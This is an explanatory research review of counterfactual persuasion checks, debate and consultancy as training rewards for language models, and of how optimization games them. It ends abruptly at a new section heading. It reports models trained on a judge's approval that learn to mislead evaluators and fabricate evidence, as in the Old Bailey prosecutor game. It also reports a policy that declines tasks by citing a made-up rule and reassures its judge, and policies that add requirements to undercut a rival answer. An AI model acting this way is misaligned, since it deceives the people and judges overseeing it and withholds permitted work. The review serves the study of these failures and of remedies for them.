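# Counterfactual persuasion checks in AI training and how optimization can game them

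## What the checks measure and how they become a reward

A counterfactual persuasion check tests whether an argument convinces a judge because its conclusion is true, by seeing how well the opposite case or a rebuttal does with the same judge. Such checks are useful for training AI systems, mainly large language models, on questions whose answers the trainers cannot look up. In this training, a judge (a person or another model) reads what the system wrote and gives a verdict, which becomes the reward, the number that training pushes up. A system can raise its reward by being right more often or by getting better at convincing the judge, and the reward alone doesn't show which happened.

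### Training on a verdict

The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to one question, and the judge scores each of them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats with the next question. When the scores derive from human ratings, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rarely score the responses during training because, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, optimization uses far too many responses for live human feedback to be practical. Developers instead train a reward model to imitate the raters and use its score. Another variant uses a general-purpose language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*,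 Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) collect eight separate verdicts from a frozen judge (one that training never updates) and set the policy's reward to the share it wins, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75.

In that loop, correctness affects the reward only through the judge. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, it gets the same reward as a right one, and the update makes similar answers more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in ordinary RLHF. Human evaluators had about three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions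 and 18.3% on the programming tasks, even though nobody had asked the models to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded persuasion directly, using the judge's final belief minus its starting belief. Fabricated claims multiplied, since that reward does not distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion.

A plausible explanation can make AI judges more likely to accept a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares how 14 AI judges treat wrong answers with and without an explanation. A plain, plausible explanation cut the average rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points. An explanation written to persuade cut it by 12.5, so the rhetoric added nothing. When given a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36 to 39% of the answers they had previously marked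 "definitely incorrect", compared with 10% when the explanation had no content. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when given explanations, so better judges may well reduce the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports that judges who hear only one side mostly err by endorsing wrong answers. The exception is strong judges with no transcript, who work out the problem themselves and sometimes reject a right answer. Endorsing a wrong answer is the more harmful error in training because it rewards an invalid solution.

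### Goodharting

Goodharting here means raising a measured score in ways that no longer serve the measurement's purpose. The term comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, denotes the true objective by $r^*$ and the proxy used in training by $\tilde{r}$, and calls the difference $r^* - \tilde{r}$ the proxy gap. Early in training, a high proxy score usually accompanies quality. The gap opens later, as optimization moves the policy toward outputs unlike those on which the proxy worked.

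*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can produce three outputs. Two of them come up 49% of the time each and have true acceptability 0.9 and 0.6. The third comes up 2% of the time and has acceptability 0.4. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score, which is 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for the three outputs, so their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. This reward looks fine on what the model normally writes, since the better of the two common outputs gets the higher reward. Strong optimization, though, moves all the probability to the rare third output, which raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.64 but lowers the average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.40.

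*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar case from a real training run on legal reasoning. The proxy reward favoured certain surface features of the text, and the model produced them. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward fluctuated around zero. When the score is a judge's verdict and a player wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, this is usually called judge hacking.

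### Subtracting the case for the rival answer

Let $J(A \mid x)$ stand for the judge's confidence in answer $A$ after reading the text $x$, and let $x_A$ be an argument for $A$. The one-sided reward is

$$R_{\text{one-sided}} = J(A \mid x_A).$$

The opposite-argument check brings in a rival answer $B$ and an argument $x_B$ of matched strength, which a fresh copy of the judge reads on its own:

$$R_{\text{opposite}} = J(A \mid x_A) - J(B \mid x_B).$$

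The two confidences need not add up to one, because the judge rates each argument separately. If the judge gives high confidence to any argument it reads, both numbers will be high and their difference will be close to zero.

Suppose $A$ is false, but a clever advocate raises a judge's confidence in it to 0.90. An equally clever advocate for $B$ raises a fresh judge's confidence in $B$ to 0.85, so the margin is 0.05. On another question, $A$ is true and has real evidence behind it. Its advocate also reaches 0.90, but the advocate for $B$, trying just as hard, reaches only 0.30, so the margin is 0.60. The one-sided reward is 0.90 in both cases.

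If the policy writes both arguments and is rewarded with the margin, it can raise the false answer's score by at most 0.10 by arguing better for $A$, but by up to 0.85 by arguing worse for $B$, and bad arguments are easy to write. If it weakens the case for $B$ from 0.85 to 0.30, the false answer gets the same score as the true one did.

| Invented case | Confidence in A after the case for A | Confidence in B after the case for B | Margin |
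|---|---|---|---|
| A is false, equal effort on both sides | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| A is true, equal effort on both sides | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A is false, feeble case for B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The definition therefore has to require matched effort. Both sides need the same skill, compute and information, and they must try equally hard to win. Otherwise the margin mostly reflects the extra effort put into $A$.

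The additive reward from the three-output example makes the role of effort explicit. Write the judge's confidence as $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is the merit of the answer and $s$ is whatever persuasion adds. The margin becomes

$$\alpha(q_A - q_B) + (1-\alpha)(s_A - s_B).$$

If persuasion adds equally to both sides, the second term vanishes and only merit remains. Real confidence is not additive (for example, it cannot exceed 1), but the sketch shows where problems can arise. Equal effort does not guarantee equal $s$, because some falsehoods are easier to argue for, or harder to refute, than the truths they compete with. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, encountered this problem when they rated debaters. They had each pair debate the question twice, swapping sides, and averaged the results. This compares debaters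 fairly but does not correct a comparison of answers, because an answer that is easier to argue for keeps that advantage whichever debater defends it.

The subtraction also doesn't remove the judge's own opinion. A judge who leans 0.70 toward $A$ from the start and ignores both arguments produces a margin of 0.40, whether or not $A$ is correct.

The published measure closest to this formula is the "agent score difference" in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025). It is the logarithm of the judge's probability for the true answer after an argument for that answer, minus the logarithm of the judge's probability for the false answer after an argument for the false one. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.29. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use this score to compare ways of overseeing a model. It could not serve as a training reward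 where the answer is unknown, because computing it requires knowing which answer is true. Using it also requires assuming that current models can play both the honest and the dishonest advocate reasonably well on request, which amounts to assuming equal effort in both roles. In a small test on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, a one-sided reward favored the true answer no more than the judge's unaided opinion did.

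The size of the margin that human judges would produce is uncertain. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss two-choice questions, mostly physics, probability and logic, with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Across two experiments, the first conversation was about a question the student had answered confidently. In those conversations, the AI persuaded 84% of the students who initially disagreed with it when it argued for the correct answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. On the questions students had felt least sure about, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. If that carries over to training, the margin will be informative when the judge already knows a fair amount but close to zero when the judge knows little, which is the situation people want the check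 for.

### Letting a critic reply

The re-judgment check keeps a single answer and a single argument, and lets a critic respond before the verdict counts:

$$R_{\text{re-judged}} = \min_{y \in Y} J(A \mid x_A, y).$$

Here $Y$ is the set of permitted rebuttals, for instance all those under a word limit, and the reward is the confidence that remains after the most damaging one. In the invented example, a rebuttal that exposes the flaw in the false answer might lower confidence in that answer from 0.90 to 0.20, while the most damaging rebuttal to the true answer lowers confidence in it only to 0.80.

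Nobody can search every possible rebuttal, so a trainer can either draw N of them and keep the most damaging (best-of-N) or train a critic to find the most damaging one. *RLAC* (2025) derives the second option by counting an output as correct only if it passes every test on a list that may be infinite. When each test returns 0 or 1, passing them all is the same as having a minimum of 1. Since no one can run the whole list, the method trains a critic to propose the test that the output will most likely fail. The lowest value among some rebuttals is never below the lowest among all of them, so any error from a weak critic makes the check too lenient. If the critic can only lower the false answer's score to 0.88, the policy keeps nearly the whole reward for a falsehood. It therefore matters here too that the critic's effort matches that of the proposer, which gives and defends the answer.

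The opposite failure is that a true answer can lose to a false objection. This can happen when the judge is persuadable, because the minimum runs over everything that lowers the judge's confidence, including false objections. *RLAC* avoids this by having an external validator, such as a fact checker or a program that runs the code, confirm each objection before it counts, so a critic gains nothing from a false one.

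### The 2018 debate proposal

The idea of rewarding what survives opposition goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training by self-play, with copies of one model on both sides of a zero-sum game. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and each agent is trained to maximize its chance of winning. In the paper's running example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

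To see what the opponent adds, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that returns yes or no. A single agent trained on the judge's approval solves problems of the form $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$, where the task is to determine whether any argument $x$ would convince the judge about question $q$. With an opponent, the form becomes $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$, so $x$ must convince the judge whatever the reply $y$. This is the re-judgment formula with a yes-or-no verdict in place of a confidence. More rounds make harder problems solvable, up to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the question. They called this only an analogy because it assumes perfect play and a judge who never misapplies the rules.

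For real judges, the proposal depends on the paper's central claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question, and their own evidence for it was slight. In their experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, one arguing for the right label and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the classifier was 59.4% accurate on random pixels and 88.9% accurate on pixels from the debate. But the programs could only choose which pixels to show, not lie about them, so the experiment was very different from an argument in prose.

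The 2018 paper already contains most of what matched effort requires. It says the agents should be "approximately matched in strength", because an Alice who is too strong could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Sharing weights between the agents achieves this, and the zero-sum payoff gives each an incentive to win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty but rejected the idea because the two could collude on false statements that sound consistent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later gave conditions under which the side with the correct answer can expect the larger payoff even with limited computation. However, its verifier is an algorithm, so rhetoric cannot influence the verdict.

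In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, even the same answer, so that neither is forced to lie. They considered it a safety advantage that no agent is trained specifically to deceive. The opposite-argument check, however, requires an argument for $B$ regardless of $B$'s merit. When exactly one of the two answers is right, half of the arguments it requires are for a false answer.

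Later tests of the hope about lying, this time with human judges, gave less encouraging results than the pixel game. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. Both sides had the same evidence and the same number of turns, but in most debates one side also used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, a logical fallacy or sheer length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, regardless of which side was right, so equal evidence and equal turns evidently don't ensure matched effort. Speaking order seems to have mattered even more, with judges right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of tricks in general, because Liu and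 colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge. Still, if confidence means the share of judges who pick an answer, a shift of that size is enough to flip the sign of a margin of 0.05, though it would have little effect on a margin of 0.60.

### Other names for the same things

None of these works uses the term "counterfactual persuasion check", which covers several set-ups with their own names. In debate, two models argue before one judge, who reads both. In critique, a second model attacks a single answer. In double consultancy, the judge hears a separate one-sided case for each answer. This set-up appears in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and is the closest to the opposite-argument check. In market making, the judge keeps re-judging until no further argument changes the verdict. In plain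 consultancy, one model argues for one answer and no opponent replies. It contains no check, and researchers mostly use it as a baseline for the others.

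## Rewarding persuasion with no opposing argument: the Old Bailey experiment

Wei and colleagues ran a persuasion game on 1,221 trials heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. One language model prosecutes, another acts as the juror, and no one argues for the defence. The dataset comes from *Using cognitive models to improve language model simulation of human persuasion games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Wei and colleagues study one-sided training itself, which is mostly a baseline in consultancy and in the single-player runs of a mathematics experiment.

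### The game and its reward

Each game has a short background to the charge and a fixed list of evidence items. Only the prosecutor sees the list. It makes three arguments of about 500 words, and after each one the juror replies and states its probability that the defendant is guilty. With $\mu_0$ for the juror's starting belief and $\mu_3$ for its belief after the third argument, the reward is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

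where $r_f$ is a small bonus for laying out the response in the required format.

The main prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with roughly 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Wei and colleagues trained each prosecutor for 100 steps on 1,121 of the trials and tested it on the other 100. The juror had a neutral version, which started at 0.5, and a stubborn version, which started at 0.1 and was told to discount rhetoric and move toward conviction only on overwhelming, corroborated evidence.

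The prompts told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, and told the juror that the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that whatever it revealed was "always true." The juror therefore had a reason to believe fabricated evidence and no way to check it, which probably makes this setup worse than most one-sided rewards.

Because the evidence list is fixed, fabricated claims can be counted. A claim counts as fabricated if it asserts a specific new fact, such as a named witness or a document, that appears in no evidence item. An auditor, again Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, counted these claims and looked for 11 misaligned tactics in all. Four are distortive, such as false information and misrepresentation, and seven are coercive, such as threats or telling the juror what probability to hold. The experiment measures how the arguments changed but not how often the juror was wrong, because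 it doesn't score verdicts against actual guilt.

### What the training produced

Training raised the average belief shift against the stubborn juror from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. That juror's belief in guilt started at 0.10, so the largest possible shift was 0.90, and the trained prosecutors raised it to about 0.96 on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and the number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25%.

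One of the published transcripts concerns a sailor's stolen clothes. After the first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45, citing the lack of an eyewitness to the theft or a confession. The 4B prosecutor reviewed these gaps in its written reasoning, then cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not exist during the period the trials cover, which ends in 1913. In a forgery case, the juror already put the probability of guilt at 0.92 before the last argument, but the 8B prosecutor still added a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession.

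After 100 steps of training as prosecutors, both models also fabricated substantially more in two games that weren't part of the training, and the 8B model's count of fabrications more than doubled. Wei and colleagues took the games from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy.

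All of these listeners are models, and people might be harder to fool with an invented video. The best evidence on people comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked about politics with AI systems prompted to persuade them. In one method, best-of-N, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 percentage points to a baseline effect of 7.3 for open models, but only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial ones. These gains are much smaller than in the Old Bailey game, but as in that game, the training and prompting methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, as measured across 466,769 checked claims.

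### Which tactics the reward favors

Wei and colleagues tested whether a reward for belief shift favors dishonesty in particular or whatever works. They collected 8,800 games against the stubborn juror and labeled each for 42 persuasion tactics, the 11 misaligned ones and 31 they count as aligned. To get enough variety, they told the prosecutor in some games to use only one named tactic. Strong cases are easier to win whatever the tactic, and some prompts work better than others, so they subtracted the average effect of each case and each set-up before correlating tactics with the juror's final belief.

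Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information, the tactics that training increased most, had some of the strongest positive correlations with shift size. Logical appeal and anchoring, both on the aligned list, also correlated with larger shifts, so the model could have earned a high reward honestly. Wei and colleagues suggest that optimization leads to whichever effective tactic is easiest to discover. Inventing a confession may well be easier for a 4-billion-parameter model than building a good case from ambiguous testimony.

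The label "aligned" is generous, because the 31 tactics it covers include time pressure, appeals to scarcity and playing to confirmation bias. A prosecutor could avoid all 11 forbidden tactics and still persuade in ways that have little to do with whether the defendant is guilty.

### Lying, or failing to notice

A prosecutor model that invents a witness may be able to tell that the witness is not in the record, or it may have lost track of what the record contains. Wei and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by taking 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training (steps 0, 50 and 100) and asking the model from that stage whether its claims were true. In one version, they gave the model only the case and its evidence along with the question. In the other, they replayed the conversation up to the fabrication and then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor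 must answer truthfully.

False claims invented later in training were easier to recognize as false, so the inventions were getting cruder. Yet later models were worse at recognizing the same set of false claims. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that models sometimes fabricate claims without noticing they are false, rather than lying deliberately. That seems right when the model is asked outside the trial, where it has nobody to persuade. Its answers during the trial are harder to interpret, because a model still playing the prosecutor might defend a claim it could tell was false.

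The distinction matters less when a separate critic does the checking, because a critic with the evidence list can point out that no such witness exists, whatever the prosecutor believed. It is still a reason not to ask the proposer to check itself.

### Penalizing dishonest tactics instead

Wei and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy, none of which involves an opponent. The mildest was to give the prosecutor definitions of all 42 tactics and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. In some runs they also fine-tuned it beforehand on 614 games free of those 11, played either by the model itself or by GPT-5.4-mini. This helped at first but wore off once training for belief shift began, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used the forbidden tactics somewhat less. In one transcript, the prosecutor promises in its reasoning to make no false claims, then gives a letter a date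 and a history of verification that appear nowhere in the evidence.

A stronger remedy was to change the reward:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_k x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the auditor finds misaligned tactic $k$ anywhere in the game. Since the stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.90, three detected tactics cancel everything there is to gain.

| Remedy | Misaligned tactics, 4B | Misaligned tactics, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
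|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, before training | −6.2% | −13.8% | | |
| Instructions and own clean games, before training | −19.2% | −27.2% | | |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games, before training | −45.1% | −16.4% | | |
| Instructions and penalty, after 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalty, after 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

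The penalty makes the trained models less persuasive. Without it, training raised the 4B model's belief shift by about three quarters and more than doubled the 8B model's. The last row of the table shows the best compromise Wei and colleagues found, which they consider comparable to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 playing the same game. Similar trade-offs appeared with a 14B prosecutor and with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

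Most of the improvement came from a reduction in coercive tactics, and distortive ones proved harder to remove. The formula may be part of the reason. It penalizes each kind of tactic only once, so inventing more witnesses after the first adds no penalty.

The remaining remedy was to train the prosecutor to recognize fabrications, using real evidence items, paraphrases of them, copies with one detail changed, and the models' own inventions. Recognition became nearly perfect, but the number of misaligned tactics hardly changed. The penalty reduced the tactics without much improving recognition. Failure to recognize fabrications may contribute to the problem, but correcting it does not stop the prosecutor from fabricating as long as fabrication is rewarded.

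Replacing the check with a penalty would be simpler, because one auditor reads one argument and nobody has to match the effort of two sides. But a penalty needs an auditor that can tell what is false, and here the auditor had the complete list of evidence. No such list exists for the questions where people most want a check. The penalty also makes the auditor a new target for optimization, and the same auditor produced the figures in the table. Human annotators provided some protection against this by reviewing the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, including some by penalized models, and they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. However, they were looking at the auditor's answers as they worked, which tends to raise agreement.

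A penalty also misses what the prosecutor leaves out. Wei and colleagues print a second transcript of the stolen-clothes case, argued by a 4B prosecutor trained with the penalty. The invented note and video are gone, but the prosecutor never mentions that one defendant's wife testified to carrying the bag into the front room herself. Omission is not among the 11 tactics. The prosecutor's second argument only reuses evidence from the first, yet the juror's belief rises from 0.35 to 0.82. This is only one transcript, but a defense lawyer could have pointed out both the omission and the repetition.

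### The harder juror drew more fabrication

By the end of training, the 4B prosecutor fabricated something in 73% of its games against the neutral juror and in nearly all of its games against the stubborn one. The stubborn juror doubted everything it heard but could check none of it, so its doubt mainly raised the amount of evidence needed, and the prosecutor could always invent more.

A check that only makes persuasion harder might do the same. This is an inference, because Wei and colleagues put no critic into the game, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose an honest argument brings a juror to 0.60 and an invented confession brings it to 0.90. If a critic objects to every case that the proof falls short, and this lowers each score by 0.30, they end at 0.30 and 0.60, so fabrication still scores 0.30 higher than honesty. If the proposer may answer, it can also learn from the objection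 what to invent, much as it did from the juror's complaint about a missing confession. Now suppose the critic has the record and can point out that the confession isn't in it. If this lowers the invented argument's score by 0.60 and the honest one's by 0.05, they end at 0.30 and 0.55, so the honest argument scores higher. The check's effect on honesty therefore depends on how much more the critic weakens false arguments than true ones, which the average drop in persuasion doesn't measure.

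The jurors differed in more than resistance, so comparing them is not a clean test of it. More reward was available with the stubborn juror, up to 0.90 compared with 0.50. Its instructions also called for decisive and corroborated proof, which came close to telling the persuader what to produce.

### A better judge without an opponent

If the judge is the problem, another option is to improve the judge without adding an opponent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions such as writing tasks. A strong model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge, and they trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the gold-standard judge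 score those policies.

Policies hacked every judge that did not reason, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their scores from the training judge climbed toward the maximum of 9, while their gold-standard scores eventually fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the hacking. Neither penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point nor giving the judge a list of criteria for each task prevented it.

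With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold-standard scores rose instead, slowly at first and then steeply after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. When Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policy they examined most closely, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to decline the task, justify this with a made-up rule, and assure the judge that the response was good. It did so in all 100 examples they inspected. The judge's instructions already warned against adversarial text, and adding warnings about this specific pattern did not help. GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, also preferred these outputs to a baseline model's creative writing about 90% of the time. Training with the better judge therefore still led to hacking, in a form that the gold-standard evaluator also failed to detect.

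The good scores depended on training the small judge on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Without that step, a 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard almost as well (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained against it showed ordinary reward hacking. This difference may have arisen because training on the reasoning also taught the small judge the large one's blind spots, though the experiment did not test this. Agreement on a fixed set of examples predicted very little about what happened under optimization.

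In one variant, which is especially relevant to checks that compare two sides, the judge read two outputs together and picked the better one. Each output's reward was the share of the policy's other outputs that it beat. With a reasoning judge, the policy again learned to cheat, partly by adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and that could make the other answer look deficient. Comparing two texts evidently doesn't prevent cheating if one can change how the judge reads the other. The opposite-argument check should prevent this by giving each argument to a fresh judge, but a text could still inflate its own score.

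### The 2024 result, reexamined

The best-known evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people comes from Wen and colleagues, but it now looks weaker. In their three set-ups, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading-comprehension task and found that the reward model never received the stories the questions were about. The policy received versions cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The policy therefore had little chance of answering correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

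Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer base model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study. When they shortened the stories again, as Wen and colleagues had, but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the hacking did not return. The shortened stories therefore explain why the policy failed to learn the task, but they do not explain on their own why it hacked the reward.

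In a reply published with the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original team defends the set-up as realistic because many developers truncate long texts, and people with little time cannot check a long article either. This is a reasonable defense of using a judge who knows less than the model. It is a weaker defense of using a model that cannot see the answer itself, because even a perfect check would then have few correct answers to reward. This criticism applies less to the programming result, since truncation affected only about a third of the problems, though nobody has rerun that experiment with the full text.

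## Hearing the case for each answer: consultancy and debate compared

A persuasion check can reward correct answers only if the arguing model can find them. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael made sure of this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by giving their models the full text behind each question, which they hid from the judge. They measured how often the judge picked the right answer after hearing a case for one answer, a case for each answer, or a debate between the two. This seems to be the published experiment closest to the opposite-argument check.

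### A judge who cannot read the story

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about short stories. Arnesen and colleagues took the harder ones and kept two answers to each, the correct one and the wrong one that human annotators had marked as the best distractor. The judge sees the question, the two answers, the speeches and whatever the speeches quote. Unlike the juror in the Old Bailey game, the judge is protected against invented quotations, because a program compares each quotation with the story and labels it genuine or invalid. A model can still quote selectively.

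In one printed debate, the question is why a family is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonize new planets, and quotes a relative's plan to have many children and build up a community. The other says they hope to make money, and quotes the grandfather boasting about a hundred million dollars. The judge must work out which quotation bears on the question.

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to act as the judge. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, although the advocates were right only half the time, and its stated probabilities were overconfident. Fine-tuning on about 1,600 transcripts that people had already judged made it more accurate and much better calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. It was trained on the human verdicts, roughly 10% of which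 were wrong, rather than on the correct answers.

### Four ways to present the case

In single consultancy, one model (the consultant) makes two speeches for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge is instructed to "reason from absence" and to reject the answer if a consultant defending a correct answer would have had stronger arguments. The judge therefore has to imagine the comparison that an opposite-argument check carries out.

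Ensembled consultancy carries it out. A consultant argues for $A$ before one copy of the judge, a consultant argues for $B$ before another, and the two results are averaged. In the notation used earlier, the score for $A$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(A \mid x_A) + 1 - J(B \mid x_B)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(A \mid x_A) - J(B \mid x_B)\big].$$

The bracket on the right is the margin, so ensembled consultancy picks $A$ exactly when the margin is positive. This method is the opposite-argument check, used to choose an answer rather than set a reward. Confidences of 0.90 and 0.85 give $A$ a score of 0.525. Lowering the second confidence to 0.30 raises the score to 0.80.

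In double consultancy, one judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. In debate, each side reads the other's opening speech before writing its second one. Both sides write at the same time in each round, so neither gains from speaking second.

Arnesen and colleagues tested the protocols on 433 questions. They split these by difficulty, counting a question as easier if an early version of the debate model picked the correct side when free to choose. It did so 66% of the time.

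| Protocol | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, read separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, read together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

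The four-point gain from single to ensembled consultancy comes from also scoring the case for the rival answer. Suppose an overly trusting judge gives a consultant 0.70 when the consultant is right and 0.60 when the consultant is wrong. Both scores are above 0.5, so a judge who hears only one consultant accepts whichever answer is argued and is right half the time. Scoring both consultants and choosing the higher score would give the right answer every time. Fine-tuning had already removed much of this excess trust, so the gain would probably be larger with a more gullible judge.

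Reading the two cases together adds another three points, presumably because the judge can compare the quotations directly. It also lets each text change how the judge reads the other, which is how the writing policies in the previous section learned to cheat a judge that compared two outputs.

The last two points are harder to attribute, because the debaters could reply to each other and were also trained differently from the models in double consultancy. To test the effect of replies separately, Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models for debates with one speech per side, where no reply is possible. The judge was just as accurate as in the longer debates. In the printed debate about the travelling family, both debaters open their second speeches by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, so the replies may have been too formulaic to help. The debaters had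 only 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might refute each other better.

Hearing a case for each answer, without any rebuttal, therefore accounts for at least seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. The margin is still a rough source of rewards, though, because it pointed to the wrong answer on 28% of all questions and about 41% of the harder ones.

### Training on the judge's confidence

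The debaters and the consultants both started as Llama-3-8B, an open model that Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned on speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo. They then used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. Standard DPO records only which response was better. The variant also uses how much better it was, by setting a target probability for preferring speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$:

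$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $r$ is the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly a difference in confidence counts.

The pairs of speeches come from branching rollouts. One debater, the target, writes two opening speeches while the opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the first round. In each version, the target writes two closing speeches and the opponent writes one. The judge scores the four finished debates. Each of the target's closing speeches gets the score of its debate, and each of the target's opening speeches gets the average score of the two debates it appears in.

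Suppose one opening leads to final confidences of 0.70 and 0.60, and the other leads to 0.50 and 0.40. Their rewards are 0.65 and 0.45. With $\gamma = 7$, the value used for debate, the target probability of preferring the first opening is about 0.80, whereas standard DPO would aim for a probability of 1. Each debate yields three such pairs, one for the openings and two for the closings. With 1,252 questions and each side serving as the target once, that makes 7,512 pairs. Arnesen and colleagues collected two such sets. They did not use the correct answers to compute the rewards.

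The consultants went through the same procedure with nobody on the other side, so their reward was the judge's confidence after a one-sided case.

This design encourages matched effort between the two sides. Copies of one model argue both sides, and every pair compares two speeches for the same answer. A weak speech for $B$ loses to a better speech for $B$, so the model never gains by arguing one side badly.

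### What training changed

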